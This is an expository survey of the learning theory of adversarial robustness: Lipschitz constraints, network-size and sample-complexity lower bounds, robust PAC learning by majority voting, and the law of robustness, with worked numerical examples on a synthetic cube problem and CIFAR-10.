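The score f(x) = x_d, which returns the last coordinate, has Lipschitz constant 1 and the right sign at every input. A limit on the Lipschitz constant therefore does not by itself stop a learner from using the tiny coordinate. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) make the same point about neural networks in general. Rescaling a score changes its Lipschitz constant but none of its decisions, so the constraint limits the slope of the score without restricting the shape of the boundary. They trained a network with constant 1 to fit random labels on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, with 99.96% accuracy.

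But the score x_d is at most δ in absolute value, so it certifies a radius of only δ. To reach |f| ≥ 1, we have to scale it to x_d/δ, which has Lipschitz constant 1/δ, or 100 for δ = 0.01.

Suppose a learner keeps L below 1/δ, and its score f has the right sign and |f| ≥ 1 at some input. Setting the last coordinate to zero changes f by at most Lδ, which is less than 1, so f keeps the right sign. The input now contains only the pattern, so the learner must have got φ(s) right from the pattern alone. By the bound above, this happens on average for at most ½ + n/2^d of test inputs. With a million examples and d = 27, that is at most 50.8%.

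There is a score with Lipschitz constant 1 and |f| = 1 at every input. We can build it as in the packing argument, by placing a cone at each possible input and pointing it up or down according to φ. So for any L from 1 up to 1/δ, a suitable score exists, but the learner needs exponentially many examples to find it.

The training loss affects whether a learner uses the tiny coordinate. For example, the hinge loss max(0, m − y · f(x)) penalises every example whose margin is below m. With m = 1 and δ = 0.01, the score x_d has a loss of 0.99 on every example, while a score that is always zero has a loss of 1. Cones at the training inputs reduce the training loss to zero, so a learner that minimises it will memorise the patterns. With m = 0.01, the score x_d already has zero loss. Béthune and colleagues found that loss settings such as m control the trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness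 in networks with Lipschitz constant 1.

### Robust networks of exponential size

Li and colleagues used a similar construction to bound the size of a robust ReLU network. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. They define a network's size as its number of nonzero weights, which they also call its parameters.

In their Theorem 4.3, the inputs lie in the cube [0,1]^d, the two classes are at least 2r apart, and a flat boundary separates them. Without an adversary this is an easy problem, and an efficient algorithm reaches a clean error of β from a number of examples proportional to d/β². The adversary's reach is r′ = c · r, where c can be any number between 0 and 1. For every c there are two such classes on which all ReLU networks with fewer than about

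(1/2r)^((d−1)/6)

parameters have a robust error above some positive constant. The data need not be uniformly distributed, as long as no part of them is heavily under-represented. Since c does not appear in the formula, even an adversary with a reach of r/1,000,000 forces the network to be this large.

The proof places inputs on a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates. Each of these coordinates takes the values 1/K, 2/K, …, 1, where K = ⌊1/(2r)⌋, so there are G = K^(d−1) grid points at least 2r apart. The last coordinate is ½ + r′ or ½ − r′, depending on an arbitrary function φ of the grid point. An adversary that can move inputs by up to r′ can move every input to the plane where the last coordinate is ½. To be robust, a network must label inputs on that plane correctly from the grid position alone.

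Suppose that for every φ, some network with at most M parameters has a robust error of at most 10%. One larger network with about M³ parameters can reproduce each of these networks with suitable weights. If the robust error were zero, this larger network could produce every labelling of the G points, so its VC dimension would be at least G. With errors of up to 10%, it only comes close to each labelling, so Li and colleagues count labelled subsets instead.

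For each φ, the network labels at least 0.9G points correctly. Consider all sets of G/2 points among these, together with their labels. A given labelled set of this size fits 2^(G/2) functions φ, one for each way to label the other G/2 points. There are 2^G functions in total, so the number of different labelled sets is at least 2^(G/2) · C(0.9G, G/2), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b points from a. The grid has only C(G, G/2) subsets of this size, so on at least one of them the large network produces at least

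2^(G/2) · C(0.9G, G/2) / C(G, G/2) ≥ 1.6^(G/2)

different labellings.

A class with a small VC dimension cannot produce that many labellings. By a standard bound, a class with VC dimension v can label V points in at most (eV/v)^v different ways. For V = G/2 and v = V/10, this is about 1.39^V, which is less than 1.6^V. The VC dimension of the large network must therefore exceed V/10, or G/20. Up to logarithmic factors, the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most the square of its number of parameters, and here that square is M⁶. So M must be at least about G^(1/6).

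The bound is weak in low dimensions. With r = 0.05 and d = 27, the grid has 10^26 points, but the bound is only about 21,500 parameters, ignoring constant factors. For d = 3,072, the bound is about 10^512. The same proof works for any family of models whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Li and colleagues also prove that an exponential number of parameters, about (1/(r − r′))^d, is always enough for separated classes.

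### Parameters and samples

A small network cannot represent the robust rule, so a bound on parameters applies even if someone who knows φ sets every weight by hand. A bound on samples is about learners that do not know φ, and it applies even if they have unlimited memory.

An exponential lower bound on samples implies one on parameters. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proved that if a finite list contains a robust classifier for every problem in a family, the number of examples a learner needs is at most proportional to the logarithm of the list's length. For a given architecture, networks with P parameters of 32 bits each form a list of at most 2^(32P) classifiers. If these networks could represent the robust rule for every φ on the cube, a number of examples proportional to P would be enough. Exponentially many examples are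 necessary, so P must be exponential too.

The converse fails. A single φ, fixed in advance, may need an enormous network, but a learner that already knows φ needs no data.

### Fitting the training set robustly is cheap

A network can be robust on its training examples without being exponentially large. Li and colleagues prove that for N training examples and a reach below r/2, about N · d parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For each positive example, a small part of their network estimates the distance from the input to that example and gives a large output only when the two are close. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, N · d is about 154 million.

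In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) describe how the required network size depends on ρ, the ratio of the adversary's reach to half the smallest distance between training examples of different classes. If ρ is below 1/(5N√d), about √N parameters are enough, the same as with no adversary. If ρ is above 1/(5√d), their upper bound is about N · d² · ρ⁴. This bound is not directly comparable to that of Li and colleagues, who count only nonzero weights, because Kim and colleagues count every weight. Kim and colleagues also prove that some training sets require at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d) units in the first layer. All of these bounds are polynomial in N and d.

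A network can even fit the training set robustly and have high clean accuracy on new inputs. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) constructs a classifier that returns the stored label near each training example and the output of an ordinary accurate classifier everywhere else. This adds only about N · d parameters to the ordinary classifier. The paper offers this construction to explain why adversarially trained image classifiers often stay accurate on new images but lose much of their robustness.

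On the cube, the ordinary classifier can be the sign of the last coordinate. With a million examples, d = 27 and a reach slightly above δ, the combined classifier has no clean errors and no robust errors on the training set. But for every unseen pattern, the adversary can flip the sign of the last coordinate, so the robust error on new inputs is at least 98.5%, much worse than if the classifier always answered "+1".

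A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not prevent this. Let the score equal the label at each training input, and let it equal x_d near the inputs with unseen patterns. Two training inputs with different patterns are at least 2 apart, and their scores differ by at most 2. A training input and a point near an unseen input are separated by at least nearly 2, and their scores differ by at most slightly more than 1. Among points near unseen inputs, the score is x_d, which has Lipschitz constant 1. The extension theorem then gives a score with Lipschitz constant 1 on the whole space.

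### A gap of √d for Gaussian classes

In a more natural problem, robust learning also needs more samples than accurate learning, but the gap is much smaller. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes with opposite means, θ and −θ, where θ is a vector of length √d. An input with label y is y · θ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and σ grows like c · d^(1/4) for a small constant c.

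One labelled example (x, y) is enough to get clean error below 1%. The learner sets w = y · x and labels a new input by the sign of its inner product with w. The two means contribute about d to this product. The largest noise term is about σ²√d = c²d, which is small compared with d.

An ℓ∞ adversary can change the inner product far more than the noise does. Moving every coordinate by r′ in the worst direction changes it by r′ times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. After one example, each coordinate of w is mostly noise of size about σ, so the change is about r′ · c · d^(5/4). This exceeds d when r′ is well above d^(−1/4)/c. Averaging y · x over n examples shrinks the noise in w by a factor of √n, so a number of examples proportional to r′²√d is enough for a robust error of 1%, for r′ up to 1/4.

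Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learner can do much better. If θ is random and n is below a constant times r′²√d / log d, the expected robust error is at least ½ · (1 − 1/d). With so few examples, the best estimate of θ has such small coordinates that the adversary can subtract it from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Given the training data, the rest of θ is equally likely to point in either of two opposite directions, so the learner can only guess.

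Leaving out the logarithm, doubling this bound takes four times as many coordinates. On the cube, one more coordinate does it.

The extra examples do not need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) show that a learner in the Gaussian problem can train an accurate classifier on a few labelled examples, use it to label many more inputs, and average over those. On the cube, the last coordinate reveals every label, so the learner can label all its inputs correctly, but it still needs exponentially many of them.

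In a second problem from Schmidt and colleagues, rounding the inputs closes the gap. Every coordinate of θ and of the inputs is +1 or −1, and each coordinate of an input matches y · θ with a probability slightly above 1/2. One example is again enough for accuracy, while linear classifiers need many more to be robust. If the classifier first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1, it undoes any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. The robust classifier on Prach and Lampert's cube starts with the same rounding, but the learner still has to find φ, which takes exponentially many examples.

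### How artificial is the label function?

The cube combines a tiny coordinate that reveals the label with an arbitrary function φ. The tiny coordinate is easier to justify than the arbitrary φ because it has some counterpart in real data. Prach and Lampert found directions in CIFAR-10 along which images barely vary but which still help predict the class.

Bubeck and colleagues give a bound in which the number of examples that is enough for robust learning grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so ruling out candidates in advance can greatly reduce it. The cube has 2^(2^(d−1)) possible functions, and even the logarithm of this number is exponential in d. In the Gaussian problem, the hard cases amount to only about 2^d distributions, so Bubeck and colleagues conclude that a number of examples proportional to d is enough. Prior knowledge can also shrink the set of candidates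 on the cube. Suppose d = 3,072 and we know that φ depends on only five of the 3,071 signs, but not on which five. The natural logarithm of the number of such functions is about 58. For a learner that picks any of them consistent with its data, about 6,200 examples are then enough for a robust error of at most 1% with 99% probability.

Almost every φ is hard to learn, but almost none can be described much more briefly than by listing all its values. The rule that separates dogs from cats is unlikely to be like this. People apply it robustly with a brain of limited size, so it must have a description far shorter than a list of 2^3,071 labels. Schmidt and colleagues make a related point about their own lower bound, that an algorithm with the right prior information, for instance through the network's design, could succeed for the values of θ that real data produce and fail for most others.

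Even a simple φ can take too long to find. Bubeck and colleagues construct a problem in which a linear rule is accurate and polynomially many examples are enough for robust learning. But algorithms that use only statistical averages of the data, as most common methods do, need exponentially many queries to learn a robust classifier.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, use cryptography for the same purpose. In their construction, one bit of the input reveals the label and the adversary erases it, much as on the cube. A pseudorandom function replaces the arbitrary φ. It is quick to compute with its short secret key, but without the key no efficient algorithm can tell its values from coin tosses. A k-bit key allows only 2^k candidate functions, so a learner with unlimited time needs a number of examples roughly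 proportional to k. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, an efficient learner cannot do meaningfully better than chance.

Degwekar and colleagues doubt that such problems occur naturally. They prove that if a problem has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can learn, then the problem yields a one-way function. They would be very surprised if ordinary image classification yielded one.

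## Whether robustness itself adds to the sample cost

Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in September 2026 that, for any fixed class of classifiers with finite VC dimension, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, whatever an adversary is allowed to do to an input. Yet on Prach and Lampert's cube, 20 examples are enough for an accurate classifier, while a robust one needs hundreds of millions. Both results are correct, and they differ because of which class the learner has to search.

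Let v be the VC dimension of the class. If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, then a number of examples of order

(v + ln(1/δ)) / ε

is enough to reach a robust error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, the learner can come within ε of the lowest robust error in the class with a number of examples of order (v + ln(1/δ)) / ε². One formula covers both cases. If R* is the lowest robust error in the class, then n examples bring the learner's robust error down to at most

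R* + C · (√(R* · (v + ln(1/δ)) / n) + (v + ln(1/δ)) / n)

for some constant C. These are the rates of ordinary learning. No smaller rate can hold for every adversary, because one who cannot move the input at all turns robust learning into ordinary learning.

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved the robustly realizable case independently and slightly earlier, in August. The paper's bound for the other case has extra logarithmic factors.

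### Why a learner confined to the class can fail

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) found a class of VC dimension 1 that no learner can robustly learn if it must return a member of the class. This includes the obvious robust learner, a robust minimizer, which returns a classifier from the class with the fewest robust errors on the training examples. Adversarial training approximates robust minimization in practice.

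A small version of their construction uses 300 points with non-overlapping balls around them. The class has one classifier for every choice of 100 of these points. Each classifier labels every input "+1" except for one weak point, away from the centre, in each of its 100 chosen balls. No two classifiers share a weak point. The class has VC dimension 1 because if one classifier labels two inputs "−1", every other classifier labels both "+1", so no classifier gives them different labels.

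Suppose every label is +1 and the inputs are spread evenly over 200 of the 300 points, chosen at random. The classifier whose weak points all lie near the other 100 has zero robust error. A sample of 100 examples includes at most 100 of the 200 points, so at least 200 of the 300 remain unseen. The learner must return a classifier with weak points in 100 balls, and the sample doesn't show which unseen points never occur. On average, at least 50 of the 100 weak balls therefore surround points that do occur, which gives a robust error of at least 25%. Montasser and colleagues combined constructions of every size into a single class that no such learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

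A classifier that always answers "+1" would solve the problem, but it is not in the class. A majority vote among any three different members gives this classifier, because each point is weak for at most one of them.

The 2019 paper used this kind of workaround. Its learner combined many robust minimizers by boosting, which trains them one after another and gives more weight to the points that earlier ones got wrong. The sample bound was proportional to v · v*, up to logarithmic factors, where v* is the dual VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of classifiers in the class for which every possible combination of answers occurs on some input. Since v* can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, the bound could be exponential in v.

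*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) reported that the best known bounds were still exponential in February 2025. The paper avoids the exponential by relaxing the target. The adversary has reach r, but the learner is compared only with the best robust error in the class at the larger reach (1 + γ)r. The learner trains one robust minimizer at the larger reach, then relabels each point by the majority label in a small ball around it. The number of examples grows in proportion to v, but also with the input dimension and ln(1/γ). The 2026 theorems need no such tolerance, and their bounds depend on the input dimension only through v.

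### A vote over random halves of the data

Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner keeps each training example with probability 1/2, trains a robust minimizer on the examples it kept, and repeats this with new random choices. The final classifier takes a majority vote at each point. In the exact version, each of the 2^n subsets of the training data contributes one vote. Montasser's learner also takes a vote, but draws its training sets from the data with replacement.

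Voting helps because the minimizers may be wrong at different points near a test input. An adversary can fool a single minimizer by finding one nearby point where it is wrong, but fooling the vote requires a nearby point where at least half of the minimizers are wrong.

The proof for the robustly realizable case uses a leave-one-out argument. For each of n examples, we train the learner on the other n − 1 and check whether an adversary can fool the vote on the example left out. The claim is that the adversary succeeds in at most 60v of these n tests. A left-out example is statistically no different from a fresh test input, so the average robust error after training on n − 1 examples is at most 60v/n.

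Let q be the number of failed tests. For each failure, fix one perturbed point that the vote labels wrongly, and call it the witness. At least half of the subsets that omit the example produce a classifier that is wrong at its witness. Half of all subsets omit any given example, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that is wrong at that example's witness. The average subset therefore produces a classifier that is wrong at q/4 or more witnesses. Since no classifier can be wrong at more than q witnesses, at least 1/16 of the subsets produce classifiers that are wrong at q/5 or more.

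But a minimizer makes no robust errors on the examples it trained on, because the class contains a classifier that makes none. If it is wrong at a witness, its subset must have omitted that example. A particular set of q/5 or more errors can therefore come only from subsets that omit all of those examples, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do. The class can produce at most (eq/v)^v different sets of errors on the q witnesses, by the standard bound for VC dimension v. Together these facts give

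1/16 ≤ (eq/v)^v · 2^(−q/5).

The exponential on the right falls much faster than the other factor grows, and the inequality fails once q reaches 60v.

This proof uses the adversary only to provide one witness for each failed test, so it holds whether a ball contains two points or infinitely many.

To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri repeat the procedure on initial segments of the data, each of a different length, and combine the results. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, their learner keeps the share of votes for each label and uses held-out examples to choose the share needed to predict the positive label.

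### Which class contains a robust classifier

The guarantee is relative to the lowest robust error in the class. On Prach and Lampert's cube with d = 27, the label is an arbitrary function φ of the signs of the first 26 coordinates, and the last coordinate, which is ±0.01, also gives the label. Linear classifiers in 27 dimensions have VC dimension 28, so if one of them were robust, 60 · 28 / 0.01 = 168,000 examples would be enough for an average robust error of 1%.

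For almost every φ, no linear classifier has low robust error. Once the adversary sets the last coordinate to zero, a linear classifier becomes a linear rule on the 26 signs. There are fewer than 2^676 such rules, while φ has about 67 million values, each set by a coin toss. By Hoeffding's inequality, for all but about one φ in a trillion, every linear rule gets at least 49.8% of the patterns wrong. The theorem still holds for linear classifiers, but it guarantees only a robust error close to 50%, which a classifier that always answers "+1" achieves without any data.

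Suppose instead that the class contains a robust classifier for every φ. The robust classifier for φ must give the label φ(s) to the point with signs s and last coordinate zero, because the adversary can move an input there. The class therefore shatters all 2^(d−1) of these points, so its VC dimension is at least 2^(d−1). The class of all functions of the signs has exactly that VC dimension.

| Class, for d = 27 | VC dimension | Lowest clean error | Lowest robust error at reach 0.01 |
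|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers | 28 | 0 | about 50% for almost every φ |
| All functions of the 26 signs | 67,108,864 | 0 | 0 |

With the larger class, the bound 60v/n gives about 400 billion examples for a robust error of 1%, and about 263 million are necessary. Both numbers grow exponentially with d. In the worst case, ordinary learning with this class needs just as many examples. On the cube, a learner that only has to be accurate can avoid this requirement because a much smaller class happens to contain an accurate classifier. A robust learner cannot use the smaller class, and the size of the larger one makes the number of examples exponential in d.

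Robust learning can be easy even when the VC dimension is large. Montasser and colleagues consider an adversary who can turn any input into any other. The class of all possible classifiers has infinite VC dimension, but only the two constant classifiers are worth considering against this adversary. If one of them is perfectly robust, a single example identifies it.

The 2019 paper therefore proposes a smaller quantity, the robust shattering dimension. A set of points is robustly shattered if the adversary can reach each point from two possible inputs, one for each label, and if, for every combination of labels, some classifier in the class is robust at the corresponding inputs. If m is the size of the largest such set, every learner needs at least order m/ε examples. In the cube example, the adversary can reach the point with signs s and last coordinate zero from last coordinate 0.01, with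 label +1, and from −0.01, with label −1. So m is 2^(d−1), the same as the VC dimension, and the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. For other problems, m can be much smaller than the VC dimension, and the paper left open whether a finite m is always enough for robust learning.

### The packing number in place of the VC dimension

Rounded Lipschitz functions have infinite VC dimension unless we require a margin, so the 2026 theorem does not apply to them directly. The usual substitute is the fat-shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set that the class shatters with margin γ. A class shatters a set with margin γ if we can fix a threshold at each point such that, for every labelling, some function in the class is at least γ above the threshold at the positive points and at least γ below it at the negative ones.

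With every threshold at zero and γ = 1, this size is the packing number at distance 2/L for functions with Lipschitz constant L, as in the packing argument. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer showed in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) that other thresholds cannot make the set larger, because for any two points, one of the two labellings that give them opposite labels still requires the function to change by at least 2γ between them. The fat-shattering dimension at any margin γ is therefore the packing number at distance 2γ/L.

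Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Margin in Abstract Spaces*, proved that if M is this packing number, the best possible learner needs a number of examples of order

(M + ln(1/δ)) / ε

for a clean error of ε. This is the ordinary rate with M in place of v. With γ = 1 and L = 1/r, M is the packing number at distance 2r, or 6^d for the cube with ℓ∞ distance and r = 0.1.

Restricting the learner to functions with a simple description does not necessarily reduce M. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) considers only functions that one explicit formula can produce, and finds that their fat-shattering dimension still grows like (L/γ)^d, up to constants.

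The number of points can be larger for robust error. The packing and covering bounds do not settle whether every learner needs more examples as r′ approaches r. In ℓ2 distance, robust shattering shows that every learner does.

Li and colleagues bounded network size using a grid of points whose last coordinate is 1/2 + r′ or 1/2 − r′, depending on the label. Suppose a coin toss decides each label. The last coordinate is enough to classify unperturbed inputs, but an adversary who can move inputs by r′ can set it to 1/2 for every point. A learner whose examples cover at most half of the grid therefore has an average robust error of at least 1/4.

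If two grid points are a distance s apart, inputs of opposite classes next to them are √(s² + 4r′²) apart. This is at least 2r whenever

s ≥ 2√(r² − r′²),

so the classes stay r-separated on a grid that becomes finer as r′ approaches r. With d = 10, r = 0.1 and r′ = 0.099, the spacing is about 0.028 and the grid has 36^9 points, about 102 trillion. Even 51 trillion examples are then too few. By comparing volumes, we find that at most 24 billion points of the ten-dimensional cube can lie 0.2 apart in ℓ2, so M for clean learning is at most 24 billion whatever the adversary's reach.

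This agrees with Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem, because any class that contains a robust classifier for each outcome of the coin tosses shatters the whole grid. In ℓ∞ the arrangement doesn't help, because opposite inputs next to different grid points are max(s, 2r′) apart, so s must still be at least 2r.

### Clean benchmarks, Lipschitz outputs and computing time

The theorem compares the learner with the most robust classifier in the class, while a user may want to know how much accuracy they lose, or how much more data they need, compared with the best ordinary classifier. On the cube, linear classifiers have a clean error of zero, but the theorem does not imply that their robust error is near zero. The theorem also concerns the worst distribution, so robust learning could still need more examples than ordinary learning on a particular distribution. In the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and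 colleagues, for example, one example is enough for accuracy, but robustness needs about √d. Both sample sizes are within the worst-case rate for linear classifiers, which is of order d/ε.

A majority vote is also generally not a Lipschitz function. Even if every voter rounds a smooth score, the share of votes can jump between nearby points, so a user cannot compute a certified radius from it as with a Lipschitz network. Hanneke and Shaeiri give a condition under which a learner can output a classifier from the class itself instead of a majority vote. Suppose that for any collection of classifiers from the class, some single classifier in the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of them dissent. Then on the order of (k · v · ln k + ln(1/δ)) / ε examples are enough. Classifiers that cut a line at one point meet this condition with k = 2, since the median cut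 gives the majority's answer.

For learners that must return a Lipschitz function, the known bounds have worse constants. Gottlieb and colleagues prove that any function with Lipschitz constant L that fits all its training examples with margin 1 has a clean error of at most order D/n, up to logarithms, where D is the fat-shattering dimension at the finer margin 1/16. For L = 10 and d = 10 in the cube with ℓ∞ distance, D is 81^10, or about 10^19, compared with 60 million at margin 1. By the covering argument for worst-case margins, such learners can also reach a low robust error with enough data, so the 2019 counterexample does not apply to them. Neither of the 2026 papers proves the faster rate for these learners' robust error.

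The number of examples also does not measure the computation required. An exact vote over all subsets takes 2^n runs of the robust minimizer. A random selection of subsets is enough, and Montasser's algorithm needs only v* + ln(1/δ) runs, up to a constant. For linear classifiers, v* is about d. But for every v there are classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which v* − 1 runs are too few, however many examples the learner has. With v = 10, a learner limited to 2,046 runs has a robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3 on some problem. With that few classifiers, there is always a pair of points with opposite labels that all of them treat alike, so the learner cannot tell which label belongs to which point. By contrast, in ordinary learning a vote among three minimizers reaches the optimal rate.

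Robust classification can also be computationally infeasible. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018) constructs a task for which some classifier is robust to very large perturbations. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, however, no efficient algorithm can find a classifier that does even slightly better than chance against arbitrarily small perturbations. Degwekar and colleagues construct a task for which robust classifiers exist but all take too long to run, so even complete knowledge of the distribution would not help.

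## Why fitting noisy labels forces steeper functions

In the packing bound, each point has one fixed label, and a learner with too few examples cannot predict the labels it has not seen. Real labels also contain errors. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets are inaccurate or mislabelled. For a learner that fits these errors, having too many examples is also a problem. Once the number of examples n is far above a second exponential threshold, a constant to the power d, only steep functions can fit the noise.

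Let the labels lie between −1 and 1, and let the noise level σ² be the variance of the label given the input, averaged over inputs. Even the best predictor has an expected squared error of σ² on fresh examples. A function can get an average squared error clearly below σ² on its training examples only by fitting some of the noise in their labels.

Theorem 3.9 of Wu and colleagues covers any distribution on the unit ball of any norm, for d ≥ 3. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function with values in [−1, 1] and a training error of at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant

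L ≥ (n^(1/d) / K) · (ε/8 − ½ · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)).

For large samples, K is about 110 in ten dimensions and close to 96 in high dimensions. The bound grows like ε · n^(1/d) and holds for every kind of model, with any number of parameters.

### From the generalization gap to a steep function

In the proof, the error on fresh examples is at least σ² and the training error is at most σ² − ε, so the generalization gap is at least ε.

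Functions with Lipschitz constant L cannot have a large gap when n is large. Their Rademacher complexity is at most KL/n^(1/d), the rate from the covering argument. The squared error changes at most four times as fast as the function's value, so the complexity of the losses is at most 4KL/n^(1/d). The largest possible loss is 4, and the standard bound on the gap gives

ε ≤ 8KL / n^(1/d) + 4 · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n).

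Solving for L gives the theorem.

### Crowded points

We can also see the effect directly in the cube [0,1]^d with ℓ∞ distance. Suppose a fresh coin toss decides the label of every example, so σ² = 1. Cut the cube into M cells of side s. Within a cell, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within Ls/2 of its value at the centre, so it must give nearly the same answer to all the examples there. But their labels nearly cancel, since the sum of m coin tosses is typically only about √m in size. Adding up the cells shows that, on average over the coin tosses, even the best such function has a training error of at least

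1 − Ls − 2 · √(M/n).

For d = 10, L = 10 and s = 1/20, there are about 10 trillion cells. With a quadrillion examples, every function with L = 10 has a training error of at least about 0.3.

To complement their theorem, Wu and colleagues place n points in the unit ball, each at least n^(−1/d) from the others. Labels differ by at most 2, so a function with Lipschitz constant 2n^(1/d) can fit any labels on these points exactly.

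This construction uses hand-picked training points, which are more evenly spread than random ones. Among n random points in the cube, the closest pair is typically about n^(−2/d) apart, up to a constant factor, so an exact fit usually needs a Lipschitz constant of order n^(2/d). For a million points in ten dimensions, n^(2/d) is about 16, while n^(1/d) is about 4.

The theorem only requires a training error below the noise level, though, and the smaller order, n^(1/d), is enough for that. On average, at least 37% of random points have no other point within ½ · n^(−1/d). A function with Lipschitz constant 4n^(1/d) can match the labels of these isolated points and equal zero at the others. With coin-toss labels, its training error is at most about 0.63, below the noise level of 1.

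### Too little data and too much data

Wu and colleagues also prove the small-sample lower bound discussed with the packing argument, so they warn against both too little data and too much. The two warnings concern different tasks. In the packing argument, the labels are fixed, and more examples reveal more of them. Here each example has its own noise, so two examples at the same point can have different labels, and such conflicts increase with more examples.

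In the ten-dimensional cube with L = 10, 30 million examples are too few to predict the labels of the 60 million packed points. If each of those points appears once, a function with L = 10 can fit coin-toss labels on all of them. With a quadrillion examples, such a function can no longer fit most of the noise.

This inability helps prediction. The covering argument uses an inequality to show that learning is possible, since a learner can rely on its training error when the gap is small. The same inequality leads to what Wu and colleagues call "the curse of big data."

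### The size of the bound for images

For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and n = 50,000 training images, n^(1/d) is about 1.0035. In the most favourable case for the theorem, where the labels are coin tosses and the function fits them exactly, the bound at 95% confidence is L ≥ 0.0012. If the labels are ±1 with 3.3% flipped at random, it falls to about 0.0001. Both bounds are far below 1, the smallest Lipschitz constant possible for any function that takes both values +1 and −1 in the unit ball, because no two points there are more than 2 apart.

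The theorem improves on this trivial value only with about 3 × 10^29 examples in ten dimensions and about 10^8,864 at the dimension of CIFAR-10. A smaller effective dimension would make little difference. Prach and Lampert found that distances between CIFAR-10 images shrink as the dataset grows about as they would for 28-dimensional data, and with 50,000 training images, 50,000^(1/28) is only about 1.5.

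For datasets that are very large compared with their dimension, Wu and colleagues suggest training on less data or adding coordinates to spread the data out. Neither is convincing as general advice. Discarding half the data lowers n^(1/d) by 7% in ten dimensions and by 0.02% in 3,072. Halving n^(1/d) in ten dimensions would require keeping only one example in 1,024, which would leave the learner with far less information for predicting unseen labels.

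Adding a constant coordinate leaves every distance unchanged, so it cannot make noisy labels easier to fit. Adding random coordinates moves the training points apart, so a function with a smaller Lipschitz constant can memorise the wrong labels, but these coordinates carry no information about a new input's label.

A learner can also avoid the problem by not fitting the noise. The theorem applies only when the training error is below σ², and the error of a learner that averages the labels of many neighbours, for instance, can stay above that. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level and cite experiments that support this.

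### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke study how a model's size limits its smoothness. In their law of robustness, any model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples below the noise level has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at least order

√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. A constant of order 1 therefore requires about nd parameters, although about n are normally enough to fit n labels.

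The law assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on most of them. Precisely, for some constant c, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most

2 · e^(−dt² / (2cL²)).

With c = 1, a Lipschitz constant L = 1 and input dimension d = 3,072, the probability that a function differs from its average by 0.1 or more is below one in two million. Uniform points on a high-dimensional sphere and suitably scaled Gaussian inputs satisfy this kind of concentration bound for some fixed c.

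The proof starts with a single L-Lipschitz function chosen before the data. To fit coin-toss labels on n inputs in d dimensions, the function must be near +1 on about half the inputs and near −1 on the rest, so it must often be far from its average. Ignoring constants, isoperimetry limits the probability of such a fit to e^(−nd/L²). The probability that a list of N such functions contains a good fit is therefore at most N · e^(−nd/L²). Models with p parameters of bounded size behave like a list for which ln N is about p, so a good fit is unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L².

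If n grows only polynomially with d, random points on the sphere are almost always at least 1 apart. A sum of smooth bumps, one per training point, then fits any labels with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. Storing the points and their labels takes n(d + 1) parameters, and for that many parameters the law of robustness also gives a Lipschitz constant of order 1. Such a function exists because n is far below the exponential threshold of Wu and colleagues, beyond which adding parameters no longer makes such a smooth fit possible.

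For CIFAR-10 and a model with a million parameters, √(nd/p) is about 12. But the constants in one version of the proof reduce this by a factor of about 100, giving a bound below the trivial value of 1. The law is therefore more useful for showing how smoothness scales with model size than for computing a Lipschitz constant.

Bubeck and Sellke compare this scaling with experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". If MNIST's effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law suggests 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million.

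### Weaker assumptions on the inputs and the network

The law began as a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj that a network with one hidden layer of m units must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m). Husain and Balle proved it for networks with bounded weights in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021). Their bound is inversely proportional to the Rademacher complexity of the model class, so it covers deeper networks too.

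Unbounded weights are harder to handle because no finite list of settings can approximate them all. Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with very large weights that violate the law of robustness. For two-layer networks, the original case, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear units.

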